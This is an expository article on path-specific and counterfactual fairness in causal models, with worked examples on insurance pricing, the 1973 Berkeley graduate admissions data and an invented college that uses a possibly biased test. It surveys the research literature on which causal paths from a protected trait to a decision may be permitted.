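# Path-specific fairness: letting a protected trait affect a decision through some causal paths but not others

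## Counterfactual fairness and the step to selected paths

Path-specific fairness is a criterion for judging decisions that a protected trait might affect, such as whom a college admits, whom a bank lends to, or what an insurer charges. A protected trait is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law restricts discrimination. To apply the criterion, someone first draws a diagram of how the trait affects the decision, whether directly or through factors such as schooling, income and address. They then mark each path in the diagram as permitted or barred. A decision rule satisfies the criterion if the trait has no influence along the barred paths. Counterfactual fairness is stricter because it bars every path.

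Both criteria are causal, whereas most earlier mathematical definitions of fairness compare rates. Demographic parity, for instance, requires a lender to approve the same share of applicants in every group. But different causal processes can produce the same rates. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) proved that nobody can in general determine, from the statistics of the data alone, whether a trait reaches a prediction by an acceptable route or an unacceptable one. Telling them apart also requires assumptions about what causes what.

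### A red car and a causal graph

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an insurer that wants to predict how often its customers will have accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents, but the insurer has no record of which customers are aggressive. Aggressive drivers also like red cars. So do members of a certain race, who are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents.

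Write $A$ for race, $X$ for the preference for red cars, $U$ for aggressiveness and $Y$ for the accident rate. The story then looks like this:

$$A \rightarrow X \leftarrow U \rightarrow Y$$

This is a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects and never form a loop. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, giving its value from its direct causes and an unobserved background term. In the simplest version of the example the equations are linear, and the single background term $U$ appears in both:

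$$X = \alpha A + \beta U, \qquad Y = \gamma U$$

A causal path follows the arrows forwards. In this model, the path from race ends at the red car, so race has no effect on accidents. Race may still affect the premium. If the insurer charges more for red cars, race affects the premium through an indirect path, $A \rightarrow X \rightarrow$ premium. The car is then a mediator, a variable on a path between the trait and the decision. If the insurer uses race itself in the pricing formula, there is also a direct path, a single arrow from race to the premium.

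### Computing a counterfactual

Given a structural causal model, we can calculate what a driver would have paid had the driver belonged to another race, setting aside whether it makes sense to speak of changing a person's race. The calculation takes three steps, which Kusner and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In an example with invented numbers, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 3$, and the driver has $A = 1$ and $X = 5$.

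1. Infer the background terms ("abduction"). Since $5 = 2 \times 1 + U$, this driver's aggressiveness is $U = 3$.
2. Change the trait ("action"). Set $A = 0$ and leave every other equation alone.
3. Recompute everything downstream ("prediction"). The preference for red cars falls to $X = 3$. The accident rate, $Y = 9$, stays where it was.

Real data seldom determine the background terms exactly, so the first step usually produces a probability distribution over them, and the last step produces a distribution over outcomes.

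The counterfactual keeps the person's aggressiveness fixed and lets the car change. This differs from comparing the person with a driver of the other race who also has $X = 5$. That driver must have $U = 5$, and so is more aggressive.

Counterfactual fairness is the requirement that a person's decision have the same distribution had the protected trait been different, with all its effects followed through. Formally, a prediction $\hat{Y}$ is counterfactually fair if, for every possible value $y$ of the prediction and every alternative value $a'$ of the trait,

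$$\Pr[\hat{Y}(a') = y \mid x, a] = \Pr[\hat{Y}(a) = y \mid x, a]$$

Here $\hat{Y}(a')$ is the prediction when the trait is set to $a'$, and $\hat{Y}(a)$ is the prediction when the trait keeps its actual value $a$. Both sides condition on $a$ and the person's other recorded facts $x$, because the analyst uses them to infer $U$.

Oddly, leaving race out of the insurer's formula and predicting accidents from car colour alone is unfair by this standard, since the driver above would have had a lower score as a member of the other race. Kusner and colleagues prove that an ordinary regression on both race and colour is fair. With the numbers above, the regression is $3X - 6A$, which gives $15 - 6 = 9$ for the actual driver and $9 - 0 = 9$ for the counterfactual one. The race term exactly cancels the effect that race has on the score through colour. This result depends on the graph. In a companion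 example, $X$ is a person's neighbourhood and $Y$ is an arrest record, and there is an extra arrow from $X$ to $Y$ because police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily. With that arrow, the same regression lets race affect the prediction.

Kusner and colleagues intend the criterion to apply to individuals, not only to group averages. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018), by the same four authors, explains why with a rule that depends on race and a hidden coin flip. Every person would get the opposite result if their race were different, but half of each group still gets a yes, so a test of average effects detects no problem. The rule also satisfies the definition above if nothing on record reveals how the coin fell, because the two distributions match. An appendix to the 2017 paper contains a stricter version, which requires the two predictions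 to be equal with probability one. Kusner and colleagues prefer the looser version, but the two are equivalent for predictors that compute a fixed answer from variables the trait does not affect.

### What is left to decide on

The simplest way to satisfy the criterion is to compute the decision only from variables that no path of arrows reaches from the trait. The third step of the calculation never changes these variables, so the decision is the same in both worlds. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. A variable downstream of race can enter the formula if its dependence on race cancels, as in the insurer's $3X - 6A$.

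Suitable inputs are hard to find because race and sex affect schooling, income, address, health and much else. Kusner and colleagues concede that many problems will have "few, if any" recorded variables that these traits do not affect. They propose using the background terms instead. An analyst can postulate a hidden quantity that the trait does not influence, estimate it for each person, and base the decision on that estimate.

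Kusner and colleagues tried this on a survey by the Law School Admission Council covering 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task was to predict a student's first-year average from the entrance exam score (LSAT) and the earlier grade-point average. They believed that race and sex bias all three measures, which left no recorded variable they could use, so they built two fair predictors from hidden quantities. The first assumes that each student has some amount of "knowledge", independent of race and sex, which raises the test score and both sets of grades. It predicts the first-year average from an estimate of that knowledge. The second makes a stronger assumption, that race and sex only add to or subtract from each score. It predicts the exam score and the earlier grades from race and sex alone, subtracts these predictions from the actual scores, and uses the remainders to predict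 the first-year average. They fitted every model on 80% of the students and measured its error on the rest.

| Predictor | What it uses | Prediction error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Exam score, earlier grades, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Exam score, earlier grades | 0.894 |
| Fair, hidden knowledge | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair, remainders | Exam score and grades after subtracting the part race and sex predict | 0.918 |

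The two fair models are about 6% and 5% less accurate than the model that uses every variable. This loss is modest, and part of it may not be a real loss, because if first-year grades are also biased by race and sex, a model that predicts them perfectly reproduces that bias. The error figures can't show how much of the loss comes from removing bias.

Kusner and colleagues also tested whether the other two predictors were unfair. They assumed the knowledge model was true, used it to simulate students with their actual and altered race or sex, and compared the predictions. Changing race shifted the full model's predictions and, to a lesser extent, the unaware model's. Changing sex barely affected the predictions because the fitted model contained only a weak link from sex to the scores. These results depend on the causal model the researchers chose. Infinitely many sets of equations fit the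 same data, and even experiments on every variable would not identify the right one. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge this and treat such models as conjectures that can be revised when someone measures the hidden variables.

The remainder, a student's exam score minus the score that race and sex predict, in effect compares the student with others of the same race and sex. Some people will think this comparison is exactly right in an unequal society. Others will object that a law school has good reason to care how well an applicant can read a contract, however the applicant came by the skill. Counterfactual fairness cannot accommodate the second view. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) mainly object that the definition treats the entire effect of the trait as a problem, including effects that many people accept, such as women's lower admission rate at Berkeley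 in 1973 insofar as it came from their choice of department.

### Following some paths and not others

A cause often affects an outcome along several paths, and these effects can go in opposite directions. A birth-control pill can promote thrombosis through a chemical it produces in the blood, but it can also prevent thrombosis by preventing pregnancy, which is itself a risk. In Weinberger's *Path-Specific Effects*, the effect along one path is, roughly, how much the outcome would change if the change in the cause were transmitted along that path alone.

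In work on fairness, separating the paths serves a moral purpose. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, use the example of a bank loan, where race might affect the decision directly, or indirectly through the applicant's zip code or income. They bar the direct path and the path through zip code, because redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, works through the latter. They permit the path through income because a bank may reasonably refuse someone who earns too little to repay. This choice of paths does not follow from the mathematics. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, call it a "domain specific issue" and give the example of a fitness test on which men and women may score differently, which a construction firm can justify but an accounting firm cannot. In some cases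 the direct path may be the permitted one, since a college practising affirmative action may want to consider race openly while blocking the influence of a biased test.

Suppose now that income also affects where people live. Let $A = 1$ for members of the disadvantaged group, let $I$ be income in thousands and let $Z$ be a score for the neighbourhood. Some invented equations:

$$I = 50 - 10A + U_I, \qquad Z = \frac{I}{10} - 2A + U_Z$$

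An applicant with $A = 1$ has $I = 45$ and $Z = 3$, so the background terms are $U_I = 5$ and $U_Z = 0.5$. The table shows the results for this applicant under two hypothetical changes of race. The first change affects the decision only through the barred paths, which here are the direct path from race to the decision and the path that goes from race directly to neighbourhood and then to the decision. The second affects the decision through every path.

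| | Actual | Race changed along barred paths only | Race changed along all paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, as it enters the decision | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Income | 45 | 45 | 55 |
| Neighbourhood score | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Income keeps its actual value in the middle column because the path through income is permitted. The neighbourhood score rises, but only by the part that race contributes directly; the part due to lower earnings stays. A bank that lends on income alone would therefore treat this applicant identically in the first two columns, and so meets the path-specific standard. It fails counterfactual fairness because income changes from 45 to 55 in the third column. A bank that gives weight to the neighbourhood fails both standards. Loftus and colleagues work through a graph of the same shape and write the quantity in the middle column as a counterfactual nested inside another. For the loan,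 this is $D(a', Z(a', I(a)), I(a))$, the decision $D$ with race changed to $a'$ for the bank and the neighbourhood but left at $a$ for income.

### The definition

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, state the general rule. Put the variables in an order in which causes come before their effects, and keep two values for each, an actual one and a changed one. The trait's changed value is $a'$. For each later variable, compute the changed value from its own equation, with its background term untouched. Where the arrow from a cause lies on a barred path, feed in that cause's changed value; where it does not, feed in the actual value. The changed value that finally emerges for the decision is the path-specific counterfactual. Path-specific fairness holds when, for every $a'$,

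$$\mathbb{E}[D_{\Pi, A, a'} \mid W] = \mathbb{E}[D \mid W]$$

Here $D$ is the decision, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and $\Pi$ is the set of barred paths. The three subscripts on the left identify the path-specific counterfactual, in which the trait takes the value $a'$ along the paths in $\Pi$ and keeps the person's actual value $A$ along all others. $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, which for a yes-or-no decision is the probability of a yes. $W$ is a selection of the recorded facts about a person, and it determines how fine the comparison is. If $W$ contains everything on record, the probability of a yes must stay the same for each set of applicants who have identical records. If $W$ contains only race, only each racial group's overall rate must stay the same, so a bank could wrong some members of a group and favour others without violating the criterion. Anyone who adopts the criterion must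 therefore justify both the choice of barred paths and the level of detail in $W$.

Counterfactual fairness is the special case in which $\Pi$ contains every path from the trait to the decision and $W$ contains everything observed. Consider an arrow into any variable that influences the decision. If the arrow comes from the trait, or from something the trait affects, it lies on a path from trait to decision. That path is barred, so the arrow carries the changed value. If the arrow comes from something the trait does not affect, the actual and changed values are the same. Working through the variables in order, each one therefore gets the value it would have had under a complete change of trait. So $D_{\Pi, A, a'}$ equals $D(a')$, the decision under that change. With $X$ now standing for the whole record, race included, the equation becomes $\mathbb{E}[D(a') \mid X] = \mathbb{E}[D \mid X]$,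 which is counterfactual fairness for a yes-or-no decision. If $\Pi$ is empty, nothing changes and every decision rule passes.

Barring fewer paths usually makes the criterion easier to meet, but not always, because effects along different paths can cancel. The insurer's formula $3X - 6A$ is counterfactually fair only because the direct effect of race offsets the effect through the car. The same formula fails a criterion that bars only the direct path.

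A second complication is that many path-specific effects are not identifiable, meaning that the observed data and the assumed causal graph do not determine them uniquely. According to the condition Zhang and colleagues give for graphs without hidden common causes, an effect is not identifiable when a variable that receives the trait's influence along a barred path passes it on along both a barred path and a permitted one. Suppose the bank permitted the path from income to decision but barred the one from income through neighbourhood to decision. Calculating the effect would then require the same person to have an income of 45 for one path and 55 for the other at the same time, and no survey data can show this. An analyst who assumes exact equations, as in the invented example, can still calculate a number, but it depends as much on the equations as on the data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019),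 in *PC-Fairness*, more cautiously calculate the highest and lowest values that the data allow.

### Where the idea came from

The mathematics predates the interest in fair algorithms. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a 2001 conference paper posted online in 2013, Pearl defined the effect along any chosen set of paths by switching the other paths off. The usual method, holding variables fixed, cannot isolate an indirect effect because there is no variable on the direct arrow to hold. One of Pearl's motives was legal. A federal appeals court had ruled in 1996 that the question in a discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same had the employee's race been different and "everything else had been the same". Four groups later brought causal paths into machine learning within about a year of one another. Zhang, Wu and Wu posted their account of the loan in November 2016,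 so it is hard to accept Kusner and colleagues' description of their own 2017 paper as the first explicitly causal approach. Nabi and Shpitser followed in May 2017 with a method for fitting models while holding the effect along "disallowed" pathways near zero. Kilbertus and colleagues, working independently, posted their paper in June. They label variables as acceptable or suspect, and consider judging every path one by one "tedious in practice". Kusner and colleagues put a path-dependent variant of their criterion in an appendix. Chiappa and Gillam named the idea "path-specific counterfactual fairness" in a February 2018 preprint, which later writers cite in its 2019 version under Chiappa's name alone. Nabi and Shpitser's formulation is still in use, for instance in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024), which likewise leaves the choice of barred paths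 to ethical standards and context.

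## Berkeley graduate admissions in 1973: gender acting through choice of department

The University of California, Berkeley, decided on 12,763 applications for graduate study in the autumn of 1973. It admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975) asked in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* whether discrimination caused this gap. Many papers on causal fairness start from their answer because it depends on a mediator, the department to which each person applied.

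If men and women had been admitted at the same rate, Berkeley would have admitted 277 more women than it did, a shortfall far too large to be due to chance. But departments make most of the decisions, and Bickel and colleagues could not find the ones responsible. Of the 85 departments where they could compare the sexes, four had admitted significantly fewer women than expected, 26 fewer in total, and six had admitted significantly fewer men, 64 fewer in total.

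The gap arose because women tended to apply to departments that were hard for anyone to enter. They made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English and 2% of those to mechanical engineering. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which dividing the data into subgroups removes or reverses a difference between two groups.

Bickel and colleagues then calculated how many women each department would have admitted if it had accepted them at the same rate as its applicants overall. These numbers added up to 1,433, but the departments actually admitted 1,493 women, and an excess of 60 would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. The four previous years showed no significant difference in either direction. In most of the departments that favoured women, the committees seem to have been making up for long-standing shortages of women in their fields.

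### Computing the direct effect

The 1975 article contains no table of individual departments. Later writers mostly use data from the six largest, labelled A to F, which R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley* describes as a frequent illustration of Simpson's paradox. The counts below come from *Berkeley Data*, a University of Toronto course handout. The last column, calculated from those counts, gives the number of women each department would have admitted at its rate for men.

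| Department | Men applying | Men's rate | Women applying | Women's rate | Women admitted | Women admitted at men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62.1% | 108 | 82.4% | 89 | 67.0 |
| B | 560 | 63.0% | 25 | 68.0% | 17 | 15.8 |
| C | 325 | 36.9% | 593 | 34.1% | 202 | 219.0 |
| D | 417 | 33.1% | 375 | 34.9% | 131 | 124.1 |
| E | 191 | 27.7% | 393 | 23.9% | 94 | 109.1 |
| F | 373 | 5.9% | 341 | 7.0% | 24 | 20.1 |
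| All six | 2,691 | 44.52% | 1,835 | 30.35% | 557 | 555.0 |

Just over half of the men applied to department A or B, compared with 7% of the women. These two departments admitted more than 60% of their applicants. The raw gap in admission rates across the six departments is 14.17 percentage points, wider than on the whole campus.

The causal graph has three variables: sex $A$, department $M$ and decision $D$. Sex affects the decision directly and through the department. Write $a$ for female and $a'$ for male. The natural direct effect is the change in women's admission rate if the committees treated them as men while every woman still applied where she actually did:

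$$\mathbb{E}[D(a', M(a))] - \mathbb{E}[D(a)] = \sum_m \big(P(D{=}1 \mid a', m) - P(D{=}1 \mid a, m)\big)\, P(m \mid a)$$

Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, quote Pearl's hypothetical experiment, in which women keep their department preferences and change only the sex on the application form. By the table's figures, the six departments would then have admitted 555 women instead of 557, lowering the women's admission rate from 30.35% to 30.25%. The direct effect is therefore 0.1 percentage points in women's favour.

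The natural indirect effect is the further change in the admission rate if these applicants, whom the committees already treat as men, also applied to each department in the same proportions as men. The rate would rise by 14.27 percentage points, from 30.25% to 44.52%, so the path through department accounts for the whole raw gap.

A direct effect near zero does not mean that every department treated the sexes alike. Department A admitted 22 more women than it would have at its rate for men, while C and E together admitted 32 fewer, and these differences largely cancel. Bhadane and colleagues warn that an average can hide such opposite biases. The average also depends on which group of applicants is used to weight the departments. If men had applied to the same departments but been admitted at the women's rates, their admission rate would have risen from 44.5% to 51.6%, because so many of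 them applied to A. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, a course note, weights each department by its total number of applicants, men and women, and gets 39% for men and 43% for women.

### What the calculation assumes

The figure can be read as a causal effect only if no unrecorded factor influences both where people apply and whether they get in, and if sex shares no hidden cause with either. Bickel and colleagues made a related assumption, that men and women applying in the same discipline were equally qualified, but did not test it, citing "enormous practical difficulties".

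The statistician William Kruskal objected to the first of these assumptions in an exchange with Bickel that Bhadane and colleagues recount. Ability could be a hidden factor of this kind. Suppose that only exceptional women applied to department A and it admitted 95% of equally exceptional men. Its 82% rate for women would then be evidence of discrimination against them, even though it is well above the overall rate for men.

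Bhadane and colleagues ask what the data can still show if a hidden factor links department and decision. If sex has no direct effect, each person has one fixed result in department $m$, admission or refusal, whatever their sex. The people who would get in there and the people who would not are separate groups, so their shares cannot add up to more than one. It follows that, for every department,

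$$\max_a P(m, D{=}1 \mid a) + \max_a P(m, D{=}0 \mid a) \le 1$$

A larger total would prove a direct effect. In the six-department table, the largest total is 0.32, for department C. Bhadane and colleagues also prove that whenever these inequalities hold, some model without a direct effect fits the data exactly. Models with a direct effect can also fit the data, so if we take Kruskal's objection seriously, the table cannot show whether the committees discriminated.

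### Permitting the path through department

Most writers on fairness set the objection aside. They bar the direct path, permit the path through department, and conclude that the admissions process was fair to women. Kusner and colleagues defend treating the two paths differently in the appendix to their 2017 paper, arguing that applicants control which department they apply to and that this free choice outweighs any cultural background to it.

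Their path-dependent version of counterfactual fairness keeps the actual value of every recorded variable that lies on no barred path. With $x_c$ for those values, it requires that for every $y$ and $a'$

$$\Pr[\hat{Y}(a', x_c) = y \mid x, a] = \Pr[\hat{Y}(a, x_c) = y \mid x, a]$$

At Berkeley, $x_c$ is the department. A woman who applied to English must have the same chance of admission as she would have had as a man applying to English. This is stricter than requiring an average effect of zero. Bhadane and colleagues show that, if there are no hidden factors, testing it is equivalent to testing whether sex and admission are independent within each department.

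The 1975 article's pooled tests rejected independence, in women's favour, though Bhadane and colleagues read the article as finding too little evidence to do so. Independence is also rejected for the six large departments. The University of Toronto handout reports a pooled test statistic of 21.7 for them, above the 12.6 needed for significance, and most of it comes from department A. On a strict reading, then, gender did affect admissions at Berkeley through the barred path, mainly to men's disadvantage. Whether that is unjust depends on what one thinks of committees that try to make up for a shortage of women.

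Kilbertus and colleagues judge variables instead of paths. They call a mediator a resolving variable if the trait influences it in a way "that we accept as non-discriminatory". A decision has unresolved discrimination if some path from the trait reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. This definition reflects the sceptic's viewpoint that every path is objectionable until someone justifies it. On the opposite, benevolent viewpoint, a path is acceptable unless it runs through a variable labelled as a proxy for the trait.

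If department is a resolving variable, only the direct path from sex to admission at Berkeley remains suspect. The label is easy to apply but coarse, because it accepts every effect of sex that passes through choice of department. The same arrow from sex to department covers a woman who might avoid a field because it bores her and one who might avoid it because the department advertised itself in a way that discouraged women, which *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) suggests might have happened.

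### Barring it

The case against permitting this path starts with Bickel and colleagues' conclusion that women are "shunted by their socialization and education" towards fields that are more crowded, less well funded and often worse for finding a job. Loftus and colleagues infer from this that one can judge the outcome unfair even if no admissions decision was biased.

The University of Toronto handout objects instead to how resources were divided among departments. A department rejects most of its applicants when it has too few professors and other resources to meet demand, so the departments men preferred must have been getting more resources per applicant, perhaps because men were in charge and the military paid for engineering. Bickel and colleagues offer more innocent explanations: students in the humanities and social sciences take longer to finish, which leaves fewer places each year,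 and these departments also attract people who lack the mathematics for other fields.

The complaint about socialisation concerns the arrow from sex to department. The complaint about funding concerns the arrow from department to decision, and it would stand even if every woman had chosen her field freely. Both arrows lie on the same path, so a rule that bars the path does not distinguish between the two complaints. But the remedy for the first is to prepare girls better in mathematics, while the remedy for the second is to move money between departments.

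Oneto and Chiappa (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, show how barring the path changes the quantity measured. Their graph adds the applicant's qualifications $Q$, which sex may affect and which they treat as a permitted influence. If only the direct path is barred, the women's hypothetical admission rate is

$$\sum_{q,m} P(D{=}1 \mid a', q, m)\, P(q \mid a)\, P(m \mid a)$$

If the path through department is barred too, it is

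$$\sum_{q,m} P(D{=}1 \mid a', q, m)\, P(q \mid a)\, P(m \mid a')$$

In both cases, the effect is this rate minus the women's actual rate. The two expressions differ only in the last factor, which is the women's distribution over departments in the first and the men's in the second. Without $Q$, which the Berkeley table doesn't record, the first expression is 30.25% and the second is the men's rate, 44.52%. The measured disadvantage to women rises from slightly below zero to 14.17 points, the entire raw gap.

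Oneto and Chiappa's graph has no arrow from qualifications to department. A graph of Berkeley admissions probably needs one, since Bickel and colleagues report that women's weaker preparation in mathematics kept them out of some fields. If we add that arrow, bar every path through department, and still let qualifications count directly, qualifications transmit the influence of sex along both a barred path and a permitted one. A 2005 result by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl implies that the path-specific effect is then no longer identifiable.

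None of this arithmetic is a reason to prefer one sorting over the other. *Fair Enough?* (2023) observes that the causal structure cannot show whether the path through department is fair. Oneto and Chiappa say that deciding this takes ethical and sociological thought and that a dataset alone may not be enough, but they do not say who should decide.

Which causal paths matter depends largely on whether we are judging a department or the university. The English department cannot offer a woman the engineering place she might have wanted had she been a man, and it would be strange for its committee to score her as though she had applied for one. That is a good reason to hold committees responsible for the direct path only. A university that divides money and places among its departments is responsible for more, so the larger figure seems more relevant to judging it.

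Bickel and colleagues argue for separating the paths on practical grounds, because nobody can reduce prejudice without first locating it. They feared that federal agencies relying on the overall gap would have felt justified in withholding research funds, which also support women students. This justifies measuring the direct path separately, but it does not make the path through choice of department fair. Kusner and colleagues' appeal to free choice would make that path fair if women's choices were free, but admissions records don't include why people applied where they did.

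### People who never applied

All these figures describe people who applied to Berkeley. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, argue that data limited to applicants can undermine the estimate along any path. The usual causal models use the women in the data to estimate what the men would have been like had they been born female. The equivalent step is sound in a randomised trial because chance decides who is in which group. Fawkes and colleagues accept this step for sex in the general population, since sex at birth is close to random, but it generally fails among applicants because sex and the other things that matter for admission also affect who applies.

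The 14.27 points along the department path are hard to interpret as a causal effect, because many of the men who applied to Berkeley would not have applied had they been born female. The university considered applications from 8,442 men and 4,321 women. If sex at birth is random, only about 4,321 of the men in the wider population would have applied as women, so at least roughly half of the actual male applicants would not have. For those men, the department they would have chosen as women is undefined. There is also no reason to think that the women who applied would, as men, have chosen departments in the same proportions as the actual male applicants.

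Estimates of the direct effect can also be wrong. In an invented example, 160 men and 160 women consider applying to one department, and half of each group are strong candidates. The department discriminates by admitting 60% of strong men but 50% of strong women, and 20% of weak men but 10% of weak women. All the men and all the strong women apply, but only a quarter of the weak women do. The department then admits 64 of 160 men, or 40%, and 42 of 100 women, or 42%. Women appear to do slightly better, even though each woman's chance of admission is ten percentage points lower than an equally strong man's. An analyst who knew which candidates were strong could recover the ten-point gap, but the Berkeley table doesn't record applicants' strength.

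Fawkes and colleagues list three conditions under which the problem does not arise. The data may cover the whole population, as a census does. Selection may be unrelated to the trait or to the other variables, as in a random sample. Or the different influences on selection may cancel exactly, which they find hard to argue for in practice. None of these conditions obviously holds at Berkeley. Fawkes and colleagues also consider the narrower question of how applicants would fare if their sex changed at the moment of application. The analyst would then switch the recorded sex and leave everything earlier unchanged. That may be enough for someone who wants to know only how the committees behaved, but it cannot measure the effect of pressures that had already steered women towards one department or away from Berkeley altogether.

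Analysts have to decide which people the comparison should cover, and *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) recommends that they state and defend that choice. For example, they might assess the fairness of an employer's hiring system among its own applicants or among everyone seeking similar work. These groups may differ because people may apply only where they expect to succeed.

Other researchers have worked on correcting for selection. Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for recovering an average total effect from a selected sample. Khan, Sequeira and colleagues (2025), in *Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Sample Selection Bias*, deal with separate paths. They study how a patient's social and economic position affects whether a clinic lists the patient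 for a liver transplant, directly or through a social worker's review. Clinics decide only on patients who complete the evaluation, and poorer patients may drop out because of the cost or the number of appointments. But Khan and colleagues also had some data on everyone referred to the clinic. In the simplest case, where the relevant background characteristics $z$ are on record for all these people, their formula, in the notation used here, is

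$$\mathbb{E}[D(a', M(a))] = \sum_{z,m} \mathbb{E}[D \mid a', m, z, S{=}1]\, P(m \mid a, z, S{=}1)\, P(z)$$

where $S = 1$ marks the patients who reached a decision. The first two factors come from those patients and the last from everyone referred. The correction works only if $z$ accounts for the ways in which selection is related to the decision. Applying it to Berkeley would take comparable records of people who might have applied in 1973 and did not, and the admissions data cover only those who did.

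## A model college that may weigh race but must not rely on a biased test

The Berkeley records do not include how well prepared each applicant was. Colleges often measure preparation with a standardised test such as the SAT or ACT, but a score may reflect whether a student could afford a tutor as well as what the student has learned. Nilforoshan and colleagues illustrate path-specific fairness with an invented college that cannot separate these two influences, because its admissions committee sees only each applicant's race and test score.

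In their graph, race $A$ affects the educational opportunities $E$ open to an applicant. Opportunities affect both preparation for college $M$ and the test score $T$, and preparation also affects the score. The committee bases its decision $D$ on race and score. Race can therefore influence the decision along three paths:

$$A \to D, \qquad A \to E \to M \to T \to D, \qquad A \to E \to T \to D$$

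A committee might permit the direct path, $A \to D$, to practise affirmative action, which US law has mostly forbidden since 2023. It might permit the path through preparation because badly prepared students are less likely to graduate, whoever is to blame for their schooling. The direct path from opportunity to the score covers whatever raises a score without making anyone readier for college. Nilforoshan and colleagues give access to test coaching and cultural bias in the test as examples, and they bar only this path. Someone who thinks a college should make up for unequal schools could also bar the path through preparation.

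### One applicant, three scores

With the constants that Nilforoshan and colleagues chose, the equations are

$$E = 1 - \mathbb{1}[A = a_1] + u_E, \qquad M = E + u_M, \qquad T = 50 + 4E + 4M + EM + 7u_T$$

$a_1$ is the disadvantaged group, and $\mathbb{1}[A = a_1]$ equals 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else. The background terms $u_E$, $u_M$ and $u_T$ vary from person to person and average zero. Because of the product $EM$, opportunity raises the score more for a well-prepared student.

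Suppose a disadvantaged applicant has average opportunities for the group ($u_E = 0$), somewhat better preparation than those opportunities predict ($u_M = 0.5$), and neither good nor bad luck on test day ($u_T = 0$). The last row of the table uses the model's equation for graduation, which depends on preparation and admission but not on the test score.

| | Actual | Race changed along barred path only | Race changed along all paths |
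|---|---|---|---|
| Race, as it enters the decision | Disadvantaged group | Disadvantaged group | Other group |
| Opportunity, as it enters the score | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Preparation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Test score | 52 | 56.5 | 61.5 |
| Chance of graduating if admitted | 62% | 62% | 82% |

The committee sees the applicant's score of 52. With the same preparation but the other group's advantages in taking the test, the applicant would have scored 56.5 but been no more likely to graduate. With the other group's opportunities throughout, the applicant would have been better prepared and scored 61.5.

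Suppose the committee admits disadvantaged applicants who score at least 54 and everyone else who scores at least 60. It rejects this applicant at 52 but would have admitted them at 56.5, so the barred path changed the decision. Now raise the cutoff for the disadvantaged group to 58. The committee rejects the applicant at both 52 and 56.5, so the barred path alone does not change the decision. It would still admit the applicant as a member of the other group with 61.5. That difference is unfair under counterfactual fairness but acceptable under path-specific fairness, because the applicant needs the better preparation to get in.

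The formal criterion compares averages over everyone with the same race and score, not one person's two results. Another disadvantaged applicant might reach 52 with preparation of 0 and two points of luck, and that person's score would rise to 56 along the barred path, not 56.5. Because the committee can't tell the two applicants apart, the college has surprisingly few acceptable admission rules.

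The 9.5-point gap between 52 and 61.5 is also larger than the sum of the paths' separate effects. Changing race along the barred path alone adds 4.5 points, and changing it along the path through preparation alone adds 4. The remaining 1 point comes from the product $EM$ and appears only when opportunity and preparation both rise.

For a real college, nobody could calculate the 56.5 without assuming the equations, because opportunity carries the influence of race along both a barred path and a permitted one. The effect is therefore not identifiable, even from complete records of opportunity and preparation.

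### Permitting affirmative action and requiring it

Nilforoshan and colleagues allow for affirmative action by leaving the direct path out of the set of barred paths. The criterion then places no limit on that path. The college may set a lower cutoff for disadvantaged applicants or the same cutoff for everyone. As far as the direct path is concerned, it may even set a higher cutoff for disadvantaged applicants, though people who permit the path are unlikely to intend this.

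Nabi and Shpitser instead make affirmative action a requirement. Someone chooses a set of "valid paths" from race to admission, which might run through academic merit or extracurricular activities, or might include the direct path. The effect of belonging to the disadvantaged group along those paths must then meet a lower bound above zero. Suppose the chosen path is the direct one and the bound is ten percentage points. If the committee would admit 30% of disadvantaged applicants when treating them as members of the other group, it must admit at least 40% of them.

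To apply the bound, Nabi and Shpitser look for the probability model closest to the observed data among those that satisfy the bound, and predict admissions from that model. They expect its predictions to match past decisions less well, which they accept because they regard those decisions as coming from an "unfair world". Their method deliberately increases an effect of race, whereas the model college may let race affect admissions but doesn't have to. Someone must also choose the size of the increase, and Nabi and Shpitser offer no rule for that.

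A flat bonus, given as a permitted preference, would not fully correct for a biased test. Adding 4.5 points to every disadvantaged applicant's score would compensate the applicant in the table exactly, but it would overcompensate some applicants and undercompensate others. The loss along the barred path is $4 + M$ points, so it depends on preparation, which the committee cannot see. The bonus also would not satisfy the criterion. It would lower the cutoff by 4.5 points for the whole group, and people just below the new cutoff would still be rejected because of the barred path.

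### Checking test scores against college grades

It is hard to tell from scores alone whether real tests have such a path. In the model, the disadvantaged group scores 51 on average and the other group scores 60. A researcher who knew only race and score could explain the nine-point gap entirely by preparation or entirely by bias. To choose between these explanations, the researcher needs other evidence of preparation, usually how students do in college.

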